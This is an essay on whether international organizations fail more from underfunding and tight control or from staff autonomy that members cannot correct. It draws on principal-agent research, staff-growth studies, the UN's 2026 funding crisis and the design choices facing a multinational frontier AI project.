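# Whether International Organizations Fail More from Weakness or from Runaway Autonomy

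## What it means for an international organization to be weak or out of control

An international organization is a body that several states set up and belong to, with a permanent staff to do its work. Examples include the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Scholars and officials have long disagreed about how these organizations fail. The staff may pursue aims of their own, with the members no longer able to stop them. The members may give the organization too little money, or control it too tightly, for it to do its job. Or one or two powerful members may use it for their own purposes. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would have several governments sponsor and oversee a single project to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Whoever drafts the rules for such a project has to decide which of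 these failures to guard against first.

### Members, boards and staff

The first formal international organization was the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which the river's states founded in 1815. The telegraph and postal unions followed in the 1860s and 1870s, and later the League of Nations and the UN (Thompson and Snidal, *International organization*). The number of intergovernmental organizations rose from 59 in 1945 to 283 in 2014, according to Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023). But Thompson and Snidal report that more than a third of the organizations that existed in 1981 were defunct by 1992.

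International organizations differ widely in size. The 54 institutions that Lall studied, most of them intergovernmental, had 140,000 staff between them in 2018 and spent $85 billion. One of them, the Private Infrastructure Development Group, had fewer than fifty staff when Lall wrote an earlier article on the same subject.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose mandate is to end hunger, has a fairly typical structure. Almost every state is a member. About a quarter of the members serve three-year terms on a smaller executive body, and some 4,000 full-time staff do the work. The permanent staff, including the executive head, are called the *secretariat*.

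International lawyers now include a degree of independence in the definition of an international organization. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been drafting guidelines on disputes involving these organizations. In *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Paparinskis (2023) told the Commission that its drafting committee had settled on a definition requiring at least one organ able to express "a will distinct from that of its members". Some committee members objected that the phrase added a test missing from the Commission's 2011 definition, and that "will" and "distinct" were unclear. The committee kept the phrase as a compromise. The organ need not be the secretariat, since an assembly that decides by majority can also reach a decision that some of its members oppose. The guidelines also protect the staff's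 independence. In *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Fife (2026) describes a provision on immunity from national courts whose stated purpose is to protect the organization's independent and effective functioning.

### Why states hand work over

States could act alone or cooperate without creating a secretariat. One reason they create one is that governments lack specialists in many fields. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (Dreher and Lang 2016), a review of the research, lists the professional knowledge of international organizations among the main reasons for delegating to them.

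Sharing costs is another reason states form international organizations. One disease-monitoring service for a hundred countries costs less than a hundred separate ones. But members are tempted to pay too little, because each benefits whether or not it contributes. Dreher and Lang cite a classic 1966 model in which the smaller members stop contributing before the group has as much of the service as it would like, and the larger members bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

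A government may also join an international organization to commit itself to a policy. Investors may doubt that this year's policy will survive the next election, and membership makes the policy harder to reverse. Studies that Dreher and Lang review offer some evidence that this works, finding that membership lowers political risk and brings in more foreign investment.

Impartiality matters where no state would trust another to inspect it or to judge its case. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue that centralization and independence make formal organizations useful to states. International courts are the clearest example of independence. States appoint the judges and can rewrite the law that the judges interpret, but Alter points out in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* that states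 make these courts independent on purpose.

(There is a less respectable reason as well. A government can blame the organization for policies that its voters dislike, and several studies argue that governments enter loan programs of the International Monetary Fund, the IMF, partly for this.)

These reasons call for different degrees of control. Members can share costs through a body they direct in every detail, but commitment and impartiality require a body with some independence. If a government can undo its promise by calling the staff, investors have no reason to believe the promise. Some loss of control is therefore part of what states want, and a secretariat's occasional refusal of a member's request is not in itself evidence of failure.

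### Principals, agents and the levers of control

Most research on the subject borrows its vocabulary from economics, where a *principal* delegates a task and an *agent* carries it out. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can revoke. A principal must be able both to grant the authority and to take it back. For example, the US Congress becomes the president's principal when it authorizes the president to write environmental regulations and keeps the power to withdraw that authorization. Its power to remove a president by impeachment does not make it a principal on its own.

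Delegation in an international organization runs through a chain. Voters choose a government, the government sends a representative to the governing board, and the board instructs the secretariat. (In a dictatorship the first link is missing.) Each link is a separate principal-agent relation, so a policy may have departed from what voters wanted well before it reached the staff. In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney (2003) treat these long chains as one of two persistent problems in the study of such bodies, the other being that the agent answers to several principals at once.

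*Agency slack* is action or inaction by the staff that departs from what the members want, whether or not the members could correct it. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking and slippage. Shirking means the agent makes too little effort, as when an inspector skips distant sites. Slippage means the agent shifts policy toward its own preferences, as when a lending department favors its staff's economic doctrine over the board's.

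Members limit slack with a handful of control levers:

- Budgets: members decide how much money they provide, and can cut it or tie it to a chosen purpose.
- Appointments: members choose the executive head and often influence who gets the posts below, and whose contract the organization renews.
- Reporting: staff have to account for their work through reports, audits and outside evaluations.
- Votes: members approve or reject programs on the governing board and can, with a large enough majority, rewrite the mandate.
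- The threat to leave: a member can withdraw and take its contribution with it, as major members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, have done.

A government that monitors a secretariat carefully bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with every other member, so Dreher and Lang expect too little systematic monitoring. A government that presses the staff for a favor keeps the benefit for itself. Member governments can therefore use the same means of control too little in the common interest and too much in their individual interests.

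### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An international organization is *weak* when it lacks the money, staff, authority or information to carry out its mandate. Hawkins and colleagues cite critics who say that states preferred to stand by in Bosnia and Rwanda rather than give UN peacekeepers the authority and capacity to act.

*Interference* occurs when one or a few powerful members use the organization for their own ends, against its mandate. Dreher and Lang describe a study of the World Bank that found no discernible link between economic performance and loan payments for countries aligned with the United States, while other borrowers faced stricter enforcement of their loan conditions.

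*Correctable agency slack* is an organization's departure from its members' wishes that the members can reverse with the powers they have. Nielson and Tierney test an account of how members regain control of such an organization, using the World Bank's lending and environmental reforms from 1980 to 2000.

*Runaway autonomy* is large, lasting slack that the members can no longer correct, even by acting together. An imagined example is a secretariat that has its own income and continues a program after the members have voted unanimously to end it. Real examples are less clear. Protesters at the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle made the charge against that body, the IMF and the World Bank, and critics of the European Union make a similar one against its Commission and its Court of Justice. But these accusations mostly concern escape from the public's control, and the members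 of all these bodies kept their votes and their money.

The words "even acting together" exclude cases where members merely disagree about what the staff should do. Suppose six of ten members like what the secretariat is doing and four object to it. The staff will look out of control to those four, but it may be doing what the board asked, or the board may be too divided to ask for anything. Neither case is runaway autonomy, though a divided board gives staff considerable freedom.

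Member states delegate to an international organization collectively, so the principal is the group. A single government that calls a department head with a request is closer to what Hawkins and colleagues call a third party, which bypasses the principal to influence the agent directly. A staff member who complies may be departing from what the members as a whole want, in which case the same act is both interference by the government and slack by the staff.

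Researchers run into this problem in their data. Countries with more nationals on the IMF's staff are more likely to receive IMF programs. Their governments may press for the money, or the officials may favor their home countries without being asked. Dreher and Lang concede that the two are hard to tell apart.

Weakness and slack can also occur together. Critics attack the UN both for standing by during massacres and for spending before it budgets, and both complaints can be true. A small budget limits what an organization can do for its mandate but does not determine who benefits from the money it has. Staff who expect further cuts may well protect salaries and headquarters posts before field programs, and members who see this have a reason to cut again. Lall's summary of UNESCO's record includes some weakness and some slack: near-continuous scandals, the departure of major members, and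 the loss of core functions to rival bodies.

Runaway cases will be rarer than weak ones partly because of how the terms are defined. Autonomy counts as runaway only if it is large, lasting and beyond correction, while an organization can be just slightly weak. Counting cases of each also does not measure how much harm a typical case does.

### Autonomy on paper and in practice

Hawkins and colleagues define autonomy as the range of independent action open to an agent once the principal has set up its controls. Slack is action the agent takes against the principal's wishes. A secretariat can have wide autonomy without slack, since it may use all of that autonomy to serve its members.

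Formal autonomy, which the founding rules grant, also differs from actual autonomy, which the staff have in practice. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, looks for three signs of both: officials set the agenda by proposing policies, drafting the budget and preparing the work program; no single state can block a decision; and the organization has some income that does not come from states. Each sign can be present in the rules but not in practice, or the reverse.

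Lall argues that an organization's formal and actual autonomy can differ because states' incentives change after they found it. At the founding, states have a common aim and good reason to protect the staff from meddling. Later, circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw, and individual states see an advantage in using the organization for themselves. No court or police force enforces the founding rules against them. Amending the rules usually takes a supermajority, so states that regret the bargain tend to work around it informally. Breaking the rules does some harm to their reputations, so Lall expects formal and actual autonomy to be linked, but only weakly.

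The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq formally had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. Hawkins and colleagues judge that the inspectors had little autonomy in practice, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results.

Officials can also have more freedom in practice than any treaty gives them, because in highly technical work they know much more than the governments that supervise them. Economists in the public choice tradition, who assume that officials pursue their own interests much as politicians do, expect staff to use this advantage to enlarge budgets and serve themselves. Lall instead expects better performance, arguing that the same advantage keeps self-interested states from interfering.

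A joint project to develop frontier AI would be about as technical as an international organization can get, so both predictions would apply to it fairly strongly. Designers who worried mainly about runaway staff would probably choose short budget cycles, decisions by consensus and senior staff on loan from national governments. But consensus gives every member a veto, so one reluctant government could stall the work, and staff on loan would give the larger sponsors a private channel into the laboratory. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman thinks that fear of runaway staff already leads states to build bodies too weak for their tasks. Designers who worried mainly about weakness would instead choose long-term funding, majority votes and perhaps income from selling access to the project's models. If the members later came to distrust the staff, threatening to withhold money would have little effect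 on a laboratory that earned its own.

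## The case that runaway autonomy is the greater danger

The economist Roland Vaubel has argued since the 1980s that international officials slip out of control because hardly anyone has a motive to watch them and they gain when their organization grows. Later writers added that officials can shape how governments understand a problem and help write the rules of new organizations, and that bargains between governments can make the staff's decisions hard to undo. Most of this work describes a gradual loss of control, and very little of it describes a permanent one. The gradual loss is still dangerous because it may be irreversible. Members can fix an organization's lack of money by paying more, but once they have given up their means of control, they have little left to restore it with.

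### Weak incentives to monitor

Dreher and Lang credit Vaubel and another economist, Bruno Frey, with adding international officials to models that had until then contained mostly states. In Vaubel's version, everyone in the chain of delegation pursues their own interests. Voters control their government imperfectly and the government controls the secretariat imperfectly, so the second loss of control adds to the first. Vaubel and two co-authors set out the argument, with the slogan "No delegation without misrepresentation", in the working paper *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003).

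Each government gains less from monitoring an international organization as more members join. A government that pays 20 percent of the budget keeps 20 cents of every dollar it saves by exposing waste, while one that pays half a percent keeps half a cent. Monitoring also becomes more expensive, because the organization is larger, its offices are further from most capitals, and its staff and members speak more languages. A government that finds something wrong then has to persuade more of the others to act. National parliaments and newspapers are even more removed from the organization and have even less reason to monitor it.

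Governments may not want to know how well a policy is working. When each country runs its own policy, voters can compare their government's results with those of its neighbors. Dreher and Lang, citing Vaubel's early work, report that handing the policy to an international organization removes this comparison and so protects politicians from looking worse than their counterparts abroad.

The staff's interest is clearer. A larger organization brings them promotions, prestige and influence, and that influence makes further expansion easier. Vaubel and his co-authors apply Parkinson's law, the observation that bureaucracies expand even while their tasks shrink. They add that governments find it much easier to set up an international organization than to abolish one. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* (Heldt and Schmidtke 2017) similarly suggests that organizations may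 use their money and staff to gain further power over time.

Vaubel already had some evidence for this. In his earlier work, the size of the IMF's staff did not depend on the payments problems of members short of reserves, and the size of the World Bank's staff did not depend on the number of new loans. Studies by Frey and Vaubel also put after-tax pay at the European Community, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the IMF at least 50 percent above that of comparable national officials. (High pay is weak evidence of slack, since an organization that recruits worldwide has to attract people from the best-paying countries too.)

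### The study of staff growth

Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007) tested this argument in *Staff growth in international organizations*. If each new member weakens everyone's reason to monitor, staff numbers should rise faster than membership. Their measure is an elasticity, the percentage by which staff numbers grow when membership grows by 1 percent. Without slack, one would expect an elasticity of about 1 or a little less, because countries that join late tend to be small.

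The yearly data cover 27 organizations between 1950 and 2001, including many UN agencies, the IMF, the World Bank and the European Union. On average, staff grew by 3.2 percent a year and membership by 2.5 percent. In a pooled estimate from 817 observations, which allows for fixed differences between organizations and for some changes in their tasks, a 1 percent increase in membership went with a 1.36 percent increase in staff. One of the larger increases was at the World Bank's main lending arm, which grew from 433 staff in 1953 to 6,800 in 1998, while its membership rose from 53 to 182.

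The 2003 working paper also examines monitoring more directly in 17 organizations with data on contributions. A member that pays a large share should have more reason to hold staff numbers down. The largest contributor's share had no such effect when the economists added it to their main estimates. But a larger American share was associated with a smaller staff when a Republican was president, which suggests that a big contributor needs the will to monitor as well as the incentive.

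The organizations may have added staff because they had more work to do. Vaubel and his co-authors measured tasks at the IMF, the World Bank's lending arms and the EU by counting loans, programs or legal acts. For the rest, they looked for long periods when staff numbers differed from the prediction, then checked whether an important change in tasks explained the difference. They made an allowance for only four organizations. The World Health Organization (WHO) was not one of them, although during those decades it led the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

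Staff and membership also both rose over most of the period, and two series that rise together will look related even if they are not. The elasticity fell to 1.02 when the economists allowed for a general trend over time, to 0.92 when they instead allowed for factors common to all organizations in a given year, and to 0.82 when they included each organization's past staff numbers. They concede that the difference between 1.36 and 1 may not be statistically significant.

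The figures after 1985 fit the theory least well. Average staff growth slowed from 4.6 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterwards. Vaubel and his co-authors attribute most of the slowdown to the United States, which cut its contributions to the UN, the FAO and the WHO and left UNESCO for a time. The FAO had 6,951 staff in 1985 and 4,072 in 1999, slightly fewer than in 1963. If one member could do so much to reverse two decades of growth, the organization could still be corrected. Vaubel could fairly answer that the correction came late, that it depended on who was US president, and that total staff across the sample still rose by a fifth after 1985. But those points describe slack that members tolerated for a long time, which is a lesser failure than runaway autonomy.

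### Power that does not depend on money

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore doubt that officials care mainly about budgets. They point to the many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe who opposed expanding their own organizations. Barnett and Finnemore think officials take their aims largely from the norms of their profession, and they trace officials' power to two sources other than money. The first is that people tend to accept decisions that follow impersonal rules. The second is that officials hold technical knowledge that governments lack, which lets them shape policy as well as carry it out. Both sources depend on officials appearing to be neutral technicians.

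Officials use this power in ways that are harder to see than a growing payroll. They sort people into categories. For example, the UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee affects what happens to thousands of people. They also decide what words mean. Once "security" covers human rights and the environment as well as armies, much more of a country's domestic life becomes the UN's business. And they spread models of good government, in which one reform tends to require another. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of police training. Professional police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. The work can therefore expand a long way without the members deciding to expand it.

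If this is right, cutting the budget does not solve the problem. The World Bank's influence on development policy went far beyond its share of aid money because so many recognized experts worked there. Members who want to check such an organization have to rely on figures and concepts that its own staff supply. The staff also don't have to be selfish for the organization to go wrong. Barnett and Finnemore use "pathologies" to mean failures that grow out of bureaucratic culture, as when officials follow their routines so faithfully that they lose sight of the mission.

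One reply is that strong states favor most of these norms anyway, so officials who spread markets, democracy and Western policing may only be doing what those states want. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this is possible and say researchers have to test it case by case. They cite studies of human rights and environmental policy in which organizations promoted aims that strong states did not at first support. Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international cooperation, raised a different objection with them, that organizations often adopt bad policies because they are weak and lack autonomy.

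In most of the article's examples, officials exercised power over refugees or the governments of poor countries, who have few ways to control them. The article is good evidence that officials have power over some people and governments, but weaker evidence that they have escaped the control of the member states as a group.

### Officials who design the next organization

Governments have their best chance to build in controls over an international organization when they create it. Tana Johnson, who studies international officials, argues in *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of a 2014 book, that staff from existing organizations often help design new ones. Her evidence is a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organizations. Before 1945, states designed these organizations alone. In the late 1940s, existing organizations' staff helped create about 40 percent of new ones,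 and in each decade since then they have helped create between 55 and 80 percent. They helped create 65 percent of the organizations that exist today.

Johnson's main concern is insulation, her term for states having weaker means to steer, monitor or reverse what an organization does. She measures it by whether states dominate the funding, how often they hold oversight meetings, whether they have vetoes, and whether anyone else sits on the governing body. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby 2015), a review of the book, reports one of the larger results. When officials designed an organization with little or no input from states, states are 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year. Insulation is also hard to remove, because governments need some control over an organization to gain more. And an organization that states insulated for one task stays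 insulated when its staff take up another.

The 65 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), an early version of a joint article by Johnson and the political scientist Johannes Urpelainen, divides the 180 organizations by how much officials contributed. States alone created about 65 organizations. The paper classifies about 80 more as cases where officials only provided support services while states negotiated. Officials had a documented say in the design of about 35, just under a fifth. The true share may be higher, because Johnson and Urpelainen put every unclear case in the support category.

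Johnson's leading case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science of global warming. In 1985, officials at the UN Environment Program proposed a new climate institution, which the United States and many other governments opposed. Two years later, the Reagan administration proposed the panel. Yet the United States had trouble controlling what it had apparently created. Part of the panel's money came from two UN bodies, which made the threat to withhold American funds less effective. In 2002, the Bush administration refused to renominate the panel's American chair and campaigned abroad for an Indian economist instead. The economist won and promptly criticized American environmental policy.

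Busby admires the research but rejects the conclusion that states are losing control. The IPCC gives advice, and governments still approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. States negotiate climate commitments under a separate UN convention, whose secretariat had the least freedom of nine environmental bureaucracies in one comparison. Busby suspects that states leave officials alone where little is at stake and step in when the money or decisions become important. They can cut an organization's funding, work through another one, or replace its leaders.

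States have found new ways to limit international organizations' autonomy. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, mentions the growing use of earmarked money. Heldt (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, notes that oversight has grown stronger as organizations have gained authority, partly because members thought some staffs had overstepped their mandates.

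### UNAIDS and the price of expertise

The creation of UNAIDS, the joint UN program on HIV/AIDS, is the best case for Johnson's side, because officials at existing agencies got a large say in designing an organization they had not wanted. The WHO set up its own AIDS program in 1986 and raised $37 million for it the following year, on top of its regular budget. Five other bodies, including UNICEF and the World Bank, also started programs. By 1993 the United States, the Netherlands, Sweden and other donors were tired of the overlap and wanted a single organization. Officials at all six bodies objected because each program would lose money and responsibility to the new one.

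The donors first threatened to cut off the six programs. But they needed the officials' medical knowledge, contacts in national governments and networks on the ground, all of which the officials could withhold. So the donors insisted on the merger but let the six agencies design it. The officials first wanted to choose the board themselves and have it decide all spending and hiring. The design that took effect in 1996 gave them less control but was still unusual. States take turns in 22 board seats, while the founding agencies have permanent ones, and civil society groups have five. One senior Dutch official complained that the agencies' staff had proved "too powerful".

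Johnson and Urpelainen (2014) explain the bargain with a formal model in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*. One can picture the possible designs on a line, with the existing arrangement at 0 and the design that states want at 10.

- Officials who would prefer 14 want change even more than the states do. They will work hard on the project without any inducement, so the states can keep them under tight control.
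- Officials who would prefer −5 lose from any move that the states would welcome, and no deal is possible.
- Officials who would prefer 2 accept some change, but much less than the states want. If the new organization also threatens their own programs, they may come to the meetings and contribute nothing useful.

The states have to offer the officials at 2 some influence over the result to get real work out of them. As the officials' preference moves toward 0, the states must eventually offer more influence or give up on delegating. Standard principal-agent models predict the opposite, that principals give less discretion to agents who disagree with them. The standard prediction also holds in this model if helping takes the officials little effort, or if they want more change than the states do.

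The early version of the article includes a case of the second kind. Around 1980, officials at the UN Environment Program drew up an ambitious plan to protect the Caribbean Sea. The Reagan administration proposed ending the American contribution, about a third of the program's $40 million budget, and eventually reduced it. The officials stayed in the negotiations but had less say, and the 1983 convention lacked the specific targets they had asked for. Johnson and Urpelainen also found, across their sample, that officials had more discretion in designing organizations whose work required more expertise. Organizations that states had created alone tended to be forums for governments to talk.

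States accept this sort of discretion in exchange for help, and they can decide beforehand how much to allow. The donors did get their single AIDS organization. Busby points out that the activists on its board are not full voting members, and that most of the big money later went through a different body, the Global Fund, founded in 2002. When audits there found that recipients had diverted modest sums, the board, under American pressure, imposed a general manager to run the fund's administration, and the executive director resigned. Under this model, states still face an uncomfortable choice, because they cannot have both the officials' expertise and full control.

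Johnson (2014) finds that states tend to keep control of an organization's design when the organization directly affects their security or survival, which may limit how far Johnson's argument applies to AI. A joint AI project would probably have such effects, but it would also need expertise that few governments have.

### Openings left by bargains among states

States can also lose control of an organization by accident, while protecting themselves from each other. *Unintended Agency Problems* (Bradford, Gadinis and Linos 2018) describes how safeguards that founding governments demand against their rivals end up, years later, protecting the staff and the courts. A government that fears bad decisions asks for unanimity, and afterwards nobody can assemble the votes to overrule a wayward secretariat. Each government wants posts for its own nationals, and the resulting mixed staff develop loyalties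 to one another and to the organization. The founders put the headquarters in a small neutral country to keep it out of a rival's capital, which also puts it further from all the major governments. Every member adds its favorite issue to the agenda, and the mandate becomes so broad that the staff can choose their own priorities.

Their main example is the free movement of people in the European Union. By their account, the European Court of Justice developed the principle from brief and unclear treaty language, often in cases that the European Commission brought against member states, and governments did not work it out in treaty negotiations. Governments had made both bodies independent so that neither would favor one country over another. Both then used that independence to pursue integration further than some governments wanted, and they kept defending free movement as the British debate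 over leaving the EU grew bitter.

This is probably the closest case in this literature to runaway autonomy, but it still falls short of the strict definition. Under a unanimity rule, the members can reverse the court if they all agree. When they don't, the reason is usually that at least one of them likes the ruling, so the problem is a divided membership. That may be little comfort to a government in the majority. Bradford and colleagues observe that frustrated members leave, withhold money or found a competitor, as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa did when they set up their own development bank. These steps don't restore the members' control of the old organization, but they can leave it with less money and fewer members.

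## The case that weakness is the greater danger

Governments can see many of these risks coming. They have watched earlier organizations grow, drift and sometimes defy members, and they write new charters with that in mind. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, argues that states, unlike Mary Shelley's Frankenstein, take many precautions against what they create, and he suspects that they may take too many. If that is right, the fear of runaway staff is itself a cause of weakness, and weak organizations should be much more common than runaway ones. The UN's recent finances and two counts of idle and defunct organizations support this view, though the counts are weaker evidence than their headline numbers make them seem.

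### The Frankenstein problem

Guzman starts from a trade-off. An organization needs some power to act, speak or decide to be useful, but it may one day use that power against a member. Governments can make it more influential only by giving up more power to it, which also increases the risk. A government joins if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risk.

The "monster" in this argument is milder than runaway autonomy, since Guzman accepts that states acting together still control what they have made. The danger is to a single state that ends up on the losing side, and the main example is South Africa. South Africa, a founding member of the UN, had good reasons in 1945 to think that the Security Council would leave its racial policies alone. The Charter lets the Council issue binding orders only after it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it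 bars the UN from intervening in domestic affairs. The United States, a permanent member of the Council, also had institutionalized racial discrimination. By the late 1980s the politics of race had changed, and neither the United States nor anyone else would shield the apartheid government. Guzman thinks this was a good outcome, but it shows that a government cannot know how others will use a power decades after granting it.

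The most obvious protection is a veto for every member. Guzman points out that a veto also removes much, perhaps all, of the benefit of having the organization. Suppose ten members consider ten projects. Each project would benefit nine members by 10 and leave the remaining member 5 worse off, with a different loser each time. Under majority rule, every member ends up 85 ahead. If everyone has a veto, nothing passes and everyone gets 0. Now add an eleventh project that would make one member lose 500. If each member is equally likely to be the victim, the expected loss is 50, and majority rule is still better on average. A cautious government may choose the veto anyway, because it could be the member that loses 500. This is one way sensible states could take too many precautions.

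Governments can also keep the organization's job narrow. They can define a narrow task more precisely in the charter and notice sooner when the staff stray from it, and the staff do less damage when they stray. Guzman uses this to explain why there are so many international organizations, since states would rather have many small bodies than a few broad ones. By one count he cites, the number of organizations rose from 37 in 1909 to 378 in 1985.

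Some tasks can't be handled this way. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, is broad for several reasons. A trade organization that limited only tariffs would achieve little, because a government could protect its industries with quotas or subsidies instead. Broad organizations also make bargains possible. Developing countries had little reason to accept stronger protection for patents and copyrights until negotiators tied the subject to trade. And a separate body for trade in services would have needed its own secretariat and dispute system, whose officials would have argued with those of the existing bodies over who should handle which cases.

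Guzman expects governments that give an organization a broad scope to limit its power in some other way. The WTO covers goods, services, intellectual property and more, but in practice its members decide by unanimity, except in the dispute system. The UN General Assembly can discuss almost anything and can pass resolutions over a member's objection, but those resolutions do not bind anyone. Bodies that can affect states' legal obligations more directly tend to cover narrow technical subjects, as do the Codex Alimentarius, which sets food standards, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The European Union is the main exception, and Guzman takes its uniqueness as evidence that states are reluctant to grant such powers, since they could give them to other organizations and almost never do.

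States also give international organizations tasks that carry little risk. Guzman sorts these organizations' work into carrying out specific jobs, hosting negotiations, issuing rules and opinions, and settling disputes. Specific jobs and negotiations are the safest. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which keeps the world's units of measurement uniform, makes almost no policy and poses little threat to anyone. The World Bank's lending involves more judgment and so more risk to borrowers. Guzman says that many of the world's most serious problems need organizations with broader powers.

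After the founding, a dissatisfied member can still press for changes, withhold money or leave. In 2005, after losing several cases, the United States withdrew its consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights. The withdrawal prevented future rulings in such disputes but did not cancel the earlier ones. Leaving an organization can be expensive, since a country that left the WTO would lose its guaranteed access to other members' markets. It can also be ineffective, since leaving the UN would not have saved South Africa from sanctions. Still, officials usually want to keep their members, so Guzman thinks even an unspoken threat to leave restrains them.

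This explains why weak organizations might be common, but Guzman does not measure how common they are or show that the precautions are excessive. He treats an organization's design as evidence of what its founders wanted, so a body with few powers may be exactly what its members intended. The International Competition Network, where national competition authorities exchange experience, would gain little from a wider mandate. Calling an organization weak requires showing that its members assigned it a task and then left it without the means to carry it out.

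### The UN's cash crisis

The UN's regular budget fits that description well, because the same governments approve the work, approve the money and owe the dues. The General Assembly set this budget, which is separate from the peacekeeping budget, at $3.45 billion for 2026. The United States owes 22 percent of it, China 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report.

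The UN's 2026 budget was about 7 percent smaller than the one before. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026), a commentary by a financial controller, reports that the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on January 1. The American mission to the UN puts the number at nearly 2,600. Secretary-General António Guterres gave the latest figure in October, when he told the General Assembly's budget committee that the secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). The counts probably differ in what they include, but by all of them the secretariat lost thousands of posts in a short time.

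A smaller budget doesn't help much if the money doesn't arrive. In the autumn of 2025 the secretariat borrowed $250 million from its Working Capital Fund to pay September's salaries. It then took $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals, and by Navarro's account it still nearly ran out of cash in December. In October 2025, Guterres asked peacekeeping missions to cut their spending by 15 percent and send home a quarter of their troops and police. By July 2026 only 119 of the 193 members had paid that year's dues, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected the regular budget's cash to run out at the end of August. He planned to get through September's meeting of world leaders by delaying other payments.

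Published totals for the arrears vary, mostly because they refer to different dates and budgets. According to figures an Indian diplomat gave in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026), members owed the regular budget $1.87 billion in October 2025 and $1.46 billion a year later. The year-end total for 2025 was a record $1.6 billion. With peacekeeping and two tribunals included, the debt exceeds $6.5 billion, according to a UN financial report from spring 2026.

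At the end of September 2026, the United States owed $1.31 billion to the UN's regular budget, about nine-tenths of all unpaid dues, even after paying $725 million earlier that month. China owed about $430 million as late as July but has since paid its regular-budget dues in full. The United States owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, bringing its combined debt to $4.26 billion. One cause of the peacekeeping debt is a 1994 law that caps American payments at 25 percent of the cost, while the UN charges 26.15 percent. On the current peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, that gap adds only about $60 million a year. But the Trump administration has also delayed or halted payments and is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, according to Legis1.

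An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit any budget left unspent at the end of the period against members' future dues, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Members in arrears got credits too.

Suppose the budget is 100 every year and a member with a 22 percent share pays nothing. The UN collects 78 and spends 78. The missing 22 counts as unspent in its accounts, so it credits 22 to the members in proportion to their shares. The next year's bills therefore total only 78, with about 17 owed by the debtor and about 61 by everyone else. If the debtor again pays nothing, the UN has about 61 to spend on a program budgeted at 100. Guterres called this cycle a "race to bankruptcy".

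On June 30, 2026, the General Assembly changed the rule so that, for a four-year trial period, the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Ramanathan estimated that under the old rule the UN would have given back $420 million of the regular budget in January 2027, about an eighth of the 2026 total. Peacekeeping would have lost $225 million in July 2026 and another $900 million a year later. But he said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the change only lets the UN keep going until the problem is fixed, which requires every member to pay in full.

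For 2027 Guterres has proposed a budget of about $3.3 billion, which would move more posts to cheaper cities and downgrade 14 senior positions. The proposed reduction is $40.8 million, or 1.2 percent, which is smaller than a comparison with the $3.45 billion for 2026 suggests. A 1.2 percent cut of that size implies a 2026 baseline of roughly $3.4 billion and that the totals are loosely rounded.

Some of these cuts may have been sensible. Navarro accepts that the UN has duplicated mandates and too much bureaucracy, as its American critics say. But the UN can't identify wasteful work through hiring freezes and emergency loans, because what it can do then depends on when a large member pays. The episode is also hard to reconcile with the view that international bureaucracies only ever expand. The UN lost some 3,000 posts and its officials spent the summer unsure how to meet the payroll, which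 would not have happened if they had escaped their members' control.

The UN's shortage of money also weakens the claim that members can easily cure such shortages by paying more. The members together could change the accounting rule, and they did so after about 75 years, when collapse was close. But they could not make the United States pay. Whether or not it withheld the money to obtain particular policies, a single government could leave the UN unable to do work that the Assembly had approved.

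### A nuclear agency and a four-person unit

States give security organizations very different resources for tasks of similar gravity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, had about 2,500 staff in the mid-2020s and a regular budget of just over €400 million a year. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many member states as the UN. Its permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit, which began with three posts and gained a fourth after a review conference in 2022. The convention's meetings and staff cost a total of one or two million dollars a year.

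The unit is small mainly because the members have asked it to do little. It organizes meetings and collects the declarations that governments choose to send. It has no inspectors, because the convention bans biological weapons without giving anyone the power to check for them. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. This is close to what Guzman's argument would predict for a sensitive subject. The four officials may do their job perfectly well. The weakness is in their mandate, so a bigger budget alone would not remove it.

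### How many organizations do anything

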